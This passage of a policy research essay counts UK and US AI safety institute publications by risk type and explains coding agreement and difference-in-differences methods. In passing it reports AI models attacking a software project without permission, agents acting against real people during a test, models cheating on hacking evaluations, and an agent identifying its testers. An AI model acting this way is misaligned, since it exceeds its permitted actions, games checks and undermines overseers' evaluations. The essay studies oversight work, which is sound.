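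Bengio and a British secretariat produced a report with a broader list of risks than the one in UK AISI's own research agenda. This counts against the idea that people close to the safety community simply kept social harms off any agenda they could influence. Bengio and the secretariat may have wanted a broad survey themselves, or the nominated experts may have pushed them towards one. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), however, described the project's design as narrow in scope, with a limited set of stakeholders.

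The report and the network's agenda probably differ in large part because a joint test takes more work than a survey of the evidence. A survey can give each risk a chapter and record that experts disagree about it. A joint test takes time from translators, engineers and markers, and ten institutes have to agree on what counts as a failure. Members will therefore accept many subjects in a report that they would not choose for a test.

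### Reading a compromise

The joint texts leave out loss of control, but that does not mean most members rejected the subject. By 2026 six of the ten (Britain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the EU) had taken it up in some form outside the network. The network may have avoided it because one or two governments objected, because members did not want to share sensitive tests so widely, or because Britain was already doing the work. Less interest among staff in Tokyo or Washington would also explain the omission.

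As a topic, discrimination had weaker support from the start. Of the ten members' institutes, only Japan's and Singapore's had clearly made it part of their work, and both could continue without the network's permission.

The network is better evidence of how an institute's priorities spread. UK AISI researchers built an alignment programme and invited others to help fund it, and two other network members, Canada and Australia, did. Within the network, where projects needed much wider agreement, UK AISI ended up coordinating advice on how to run automated tests. If UK AISI had hired statisticians and consumer specialists in 2023, the network's guidance might look much the same today, but Canada and Australia would probably have had no British alignment fund to join.

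## Counting government publications by type of risk

The evidence that institutes' agendas differ has so far come mostly from examples, which are easy to choose to suit an argument. Counting everything an institute publishes is a useful check. On the British institute's list of posts, about a quarter of the research items concern loss of control, a third concern misuse and none concern bias. These figures don't show why the institute studied what it did, but they fit some explanations better than others.

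### How to make a count

The result depends on which publications are counted, because an institute's blog, academic papers and formal guidance cover different parts of its work. UK AISI's blog, for instance, has no post about debate, the training method that Irving helped to invent, or about the alignment team's agenda of May 2025. A count of the blog will therefore understate the research that seems to owe most to one recruit. A count of academic papers would probably overstate it, because theorists publish more freely than people who test whether AI models can help with weapons.

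The next step is to write the categories, with rules for the overlaps, before coding anything. For the British list, six will do:

- **Loss of control and alignment:** AI that deceives, sabotages, escapes or acts without permission, and the defences against this. AI that speeds up AI research also belongs here, because the institute's founding paper put it under loss of control.
- **Misuse and safeguards:** help with hacking, weapons or crime, attacks on models, and ways to prevent either.
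- **Influence and other social effects:** persuasion, flattery, dependence, and effects on work and the economy.
- **Bias and discrimination:** models that treat some groups worse than others, or work less well for them.
- **Testing methods and tools:** how to test models, and test results whose summary names no particular risk.
- **Organisational news:** partnerships, grants, appointments, meetings, and plans or reviews that cover several risks.

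A tool for studying one risk counts under that risk. AISI's own labels don't substitute well for these categories. It uses the label "Organisation" for its inquiry into why Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software project without permission, and its *Cyber and Autonomous Systems* groups RepliBench, the test of self-replication, with research on hacking.

One person then assigns every item to a category, and a second person repeats the work without seeing the first person's answers. They could simply report how often they agreed, but two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

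κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the share of items on which the coders agreed, and p<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree if each assigned categories at random, using each category as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two coders decide whether each of 100 posts is about loss of control:

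| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 20 | 10 |
| First coder: no | 5 | 65 |

The two coders agree on 85 of the 100 posts, so p<sub>o</sub> is 0.85. The first coder said yes to 30 per cent of posts and the second to 25 per cent. By chance, they would both say yes to 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5 per cent and both say no to 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5 per cent, which makes p<sub>e</sub> 0.60. Kappa is then 0.25 / 0.40, or about 0.63, well below the raw agreement of 0.85.

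The correction matters most for rare categories such as bias. If each coder marked two posts out of 100 as being about bias, with no overlap, they would still agree on 96 per cent of the posts. Kappa would be slightly below zero, because they would never have agreed that a post was about bias.

### The British list

In November 2026, AISI's website listed 97 posts, dated from 5 February 2024 to 26 October 2026. For the counts below, one reader coded each post from its title and summary. Nobody repeated the coding, so there is no measure of agreement between coders (kappa). In each cell, the first percentage is the share of all posts and the second is the share excluding organisational news.

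| Category | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to November | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control and alignment | 2 (9%; 15%) | 7 (21%; 26%) | 10 (24%; 30%) | 19 (20%; 26%) |
| Misuse and safeguards | 2 (9%; 15%) | 9 (27%; 33%) | 13 (32%; 39%) | 24 (25%; 33%) |
| Influence and other social effects | 1 (4%; 8%) | 3 (9%; 11%) | 4 (10%; 12%) | 8 (8%; 11%) |
| Bias and discrimination | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Testing methods and tools | 8 (35%; 62%) | 8 (24%; 30%) | 6 (15%; 18%) | 22 (23%; 30%) |
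| Organisational news | 10 (43%; –) | 6 (18%; –) | 8 (20%; –) | 24 (25%; –) |
| All posts | 23 | 33 | 41 | 97 |

In almost three years, the institute published no title or summary containing the words "bias," "discrimination" or "fairness." Some of the research could still have touched on the subject, since a two-line summary leaves out most of a paper, but the institute never presented it as a main topic.

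Several posts could fit another category. "Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations", from July 2026, reports that models cheated in all of the institute's tests of hacking ability. It counts as loss of control here, but cheating also makes test scores unreliable, so a second coder might reasonably have chosen testing methods. A 2024 post covers interviews that the institute paid the research group Epoch AI to conduct with AI researchers about how far AI could automate their own work. The founding paper's wording places this under loss of control, but the summary is about predictions and how to evaluate the relevant abilities. Loss of control had only two posts that year, so moving this one would halve the figure.

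Loss of control would fall from 26 to 21 per cent of the research posts if those two posts moved to testing methods, along with a software library for experiments on controlling AI and a post about an agent that worked out who was testing it. The broad picture therefore doesn't depend on how these four are classified.

The rise in loss of control from 15 to 30 per cent probably reflects mostly a fall in posts on testing methods, from 62 to 18 per cent over the same period, rather than a change of agenda. The institute spent much of its first year building tools and explaining how it tested, then published more results, so the share of every risk went up. The balance between the two largest risks hardly moved. Loss of control accounted for two of the four posts on either subject in 2024, seven of 16 (44 per cent) in 2025 and ten of 23 (43 per cent) in 2026.

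Two of the 15 research posts published before the institute changed its name in February 2025 concerned loss of control, compared with 17 of the 58 published since. Kyle's new emphasis on security evidently did not stop the institute from publishing on the subject. Posts on misuse grew just as fast, which does not fit well with a simple version of the staffing explanation, in which alignment specialists gradually take over an institute.

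Some of the recent posts were responses to events. Of the ten posts on loss of control in 2026, two are about the incident in which AI agents acted against real people during one of the institute's own tests, which almost any testing body would have had to write about. A third reports similar, simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra.

All three posts on crime came after Kyle announced the criminal misuse team. One is about the crimes AI might make possible, one about child sexual abuse material, and one about fraud and cybercrime.

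Counting by type of risk is worse at following a single research programme. The institute's three posts devoted to safety cases fall into three different categories, because one was about loss of control, one about hacking and one about company safety plans in general. Measuring Irving's influence would require a second set of categories, based on methods instead of risks.

### The American list

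The US centre publishes less, and NIST's list of its output shows only the opening words of each item. It has 21 entries, going back to late 2024. By the same rules, and with some help from what the documents themselves contain, seven are organisational news. The other 14 divide like this:

- five assessments of Chinese models
- five items on testing methods, or results that name no particular risk
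- one set of guidelines on misuse
- one set of practices for dealing with AI agents that get out of control
- two entries that break off before they reach their subject.

The five reports on Chinese models mostly concern hacking and security, though some also cover censorship. If all five count as misuse, misuse makes up half of the 12 classifiable research items. One of the 12, about 8 per cent, is about loss of control, compared with 26 per cent in Britain. As in Britain, none is about discrimination.

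There are so few items that one more report on rogue agents would have doubled the American figure for loss of control. The list may also omit work that the centre finished but could not release, since officials reportedly told it to pause public reports in June 2026. The count therefore adds only a little support to the impression that the centre does much less on alignment than its British counterpart.

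### Larger counts to compare with

A third of the research posts are about misuse, which could be a high or low share depending on what one expects from a body of this kind. Four recent studies coded much larger sets of documents, and each provides a different baseline.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares AI companies with universities, so it gives an idea of what recruits from company laboratories were used to. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) covers the wider research field, sorting papers on AI safety and AI ethics by the risks they address. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) looks at who writes papers with whom in the same two fields, which helps in thinking about hiring. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector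 Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines laws, orders and guidance, which reflect the interests of American politicians and officials.

| Study | Sample | Categories | Who did the coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strauss and colleagues | 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities, January 2020 to March 2025 | Eight, one per paper | A language model |
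| Roytburg and Miller | 6,442 papers from 12 conferences, 2020 to 2025 | Safety, ethics or mixed | Keywords, with a language model to remove irrelevant papers |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | 1,780 safety papers and 1,770 ethics papers, up to July 2025 | 56 safety risks and 60 ethics risks, up to three per paper | One of the two authors |
| Hung and colleagues | 684 federal documents, January 2020 to January 2026 | 24 risks and 14 economic sectors | A language model |

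Each of the four can be criticized on points that matter for a count. Roytburg and Miller report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 for two people who checked a sample of 120 filtering decisions. But they also report that the two agreed on 111 decisions, and 111 divided by 120 is exactly 0.925, so the figure appears to be the simple rate of agreement, not corrected for chance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh shuffled the papers and the order of the categories to reduce coding bias, but report no second coder.

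The sample that Strauss and colleagues used seems to omit an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. The coding of the federal documents comes from an MIT project that chose its language model after comparing several models with human experts on only six documents. MIT, which ran the project on a larger set of about 1,000 documents, warns that the model tended to mark a risk as covered wherever a text used the language of governance. All four are reliable enough to show large differences, but not small ones.

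The British institute's lack of posts on bias differs greatly from the ethics literature, where Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh tagged 843 of the 1,770 papers, nearly half, with bias in automated decisions. Their 56 safety risks don't include discrimination. Strauss and colleagues found that research on ethics and bias was far more prominent in universities than in companies, which had concentrated on alignment and testing. In both respects, the British institute's output resembles that of the places where many of its early specialists had worked.

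The British institute's posts cover a very different mix of risks from American government documents. Hung and colleagues found that 87 of the 684 documents (13 per cent) mentioned unfair discrimination and 38 (6 per cent) mentioned AI pursuing its own goals. Of the 87, 37 described measures in any detail, as did ten of the 38. Officials and legislators writing about AI in general therefore mentioned discrimination more than twice as often as misaligned AI, while the British institute has 19 posts on loss of control and none on bias.

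The counts are evidence for the staffing explanation, but weaker evidence than they appear to be, because the American documents cover subjects from health care to weather forecasting and many are bills that never became law. A difference in task explains part of the contrast, as it does with NIST's Generative AI Profile.

Misuse, by contrast, makes up a larger share of the British research posts than of the safety papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used their tag for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons 21 times and their tag for cyber attacks 40 times. Adding every kind of attack on models that they list under adversarial attacks would bring the total to at most 375 papers, or 21 per cent of the safety papers, even if no paper had more than one of these tags. Misuse is the subject of 33 per cent of the British research posts, and most of those are about hacking, weapons and crime rather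 than attacks on models.

Researchers who carried on with their field's usual subjects would not have produced that agenda. In the federal documents, however, the security of AI systems was the most common risk, with 332 mentions. The institute's work on misuse seems to follow the government's interests, much as the mandate and security explanations predict.

Strauss and colleagues searched their wider set of generative AI papers for terms related to influence, such as persuasion, sycophancy and addiction. They divided each paper among institutions according to its authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. The five companies produced six papers on these topics in more than five years and the universities produced 16, about 0.4 per cent of each group's total. Posts on persuasion, voters, flattery and human-like AI make up a far larger share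 of UK AISI's output, though its list is much shorter. Company habits and general academic fashion don't explain this focus very well, so the founding paper's instructions and Summerfield's choice of projects are more likely causes.

Roytburg and Miller's study of co-authors bears on who was available to hire. They found 2,874 papers purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 that mixed the two. A government that recruited people who wrote such papers, without regard to field, should have ended up with a fair number from each. There were plenty of ethics researchers, though fewer of them had experience testing the most advanced models.

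About 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest routes from safety researchers to ethics researchers, so the links between the fields depended on very few people. Hiring through former colleagues would therefore have brought in few people from the other field. But the division is less sharp than these figures imply, because roughly half of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields.

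### What the lists leave out

Publication counts miss secret work, and they miss more of it for some risks than for others. AISI says in its research agenda that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and aims, and it gives no details of its work on dual-use science, which includes chemistry and biology. Its blog has only two posts labelled "Chem-Bio", both from 26 October 2026, although the institute was already testing models' knowledge of chemistry and biology in spring 2024. Misuse therefore probably accounts for more than a third of AISI's work, and loss of control for less than its share of publications.

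The items also represent very different amounts of work and money. The persuasion study with almost 77,000 participants counts as one post, and so does the announcement of a partnership with a company that makes artificial voices. The £27 million alignment fund appears once, as organisational news. A preview of AISI's papers for the 2025 NeurIPS conference also counts as organisational news under these rules, although it describes several pieces of research, including a review of 445 tests for language models and a study of how to stop people from removing a model's safeguards.

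Money or staff time would be a better unit than posts, but the institute has not published either by subject. A coder could at most weight each post by something visible, such as its paper's length or number of authors. Neither is very satisfactory, because a short mathematical proof can take a year and papers on large experiments often have many authors.

### Separating staff from mandate

Even a perfect count would describe only an institute's agenda, not whether ministers or staff chose it. Economists often address this kind of problem with a difference-in-differences comparison, which takes the change in a group that received some treatment and subtracts the change in a similar group that did not.

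Here the treatment would be the arrival of recruits from the safety community. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Institute A hires several of them and Institute B hires none. The table gives the share of each institute's publications that concern loss of control:

| Invented example | Before the hiring | After the hiring | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute A | 10% | 30% | +20 points |
| Institute B | 5% | 12% | +7 points |

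The difference-in-differences estimate is 20 − 7 = 13 points, which is A's increase minus the other institute's. Comparing the two only afterwards would give 18 points, which is too high because A already did more on the subject before anyone arrived. Looking only at A would give 20 points, but some of that increase reflects growth in the subject everywhere, perhaps because models had become more capable.

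The estimate assumes that without the recruits, A's share would have risen by the same 7 points as B's. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. If A's ministers also became more worried about loss of control that year, and this would have raised A's share by an extra 10 points whoever the staff were, the true effect of the recruits would be only 3 points. Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more believable, but something else could still have changed at the same time as the hiring.

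The real institutes are poorly suited to this method. The British list begins in February 2024, months after the first recruits from the safety community arrived, so there is no earlier period to compare. The American centre can't serve as Institute B because Christiano joined it in the same month that Irving started in London. Japan's institute had no such recruits, but its budget and task were too different. Institutes also copy one another. For example, Canada and Australia put money into Britain's alignment fund. If B takes up A's subject in this way, subtracting B's change makes the effect of A's recruits look smaller than it was.

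The departures from the alignment team in 2026 suit the method better, because the British institute has more than two years of posts from before them. One could compare the change in its alignment research with the change in its hacking research over the same years. The same ministers oversee both, so the comparison would largely cancel out a general shift in the government's interest in AI, but not a shift in favour of hacking research alone. The institute also got a new director and moved to the Cabinet Office in 2026. Whoever does the count in 2028 will have to find out whether any of these changes affected the instructions for one subject and not the other.
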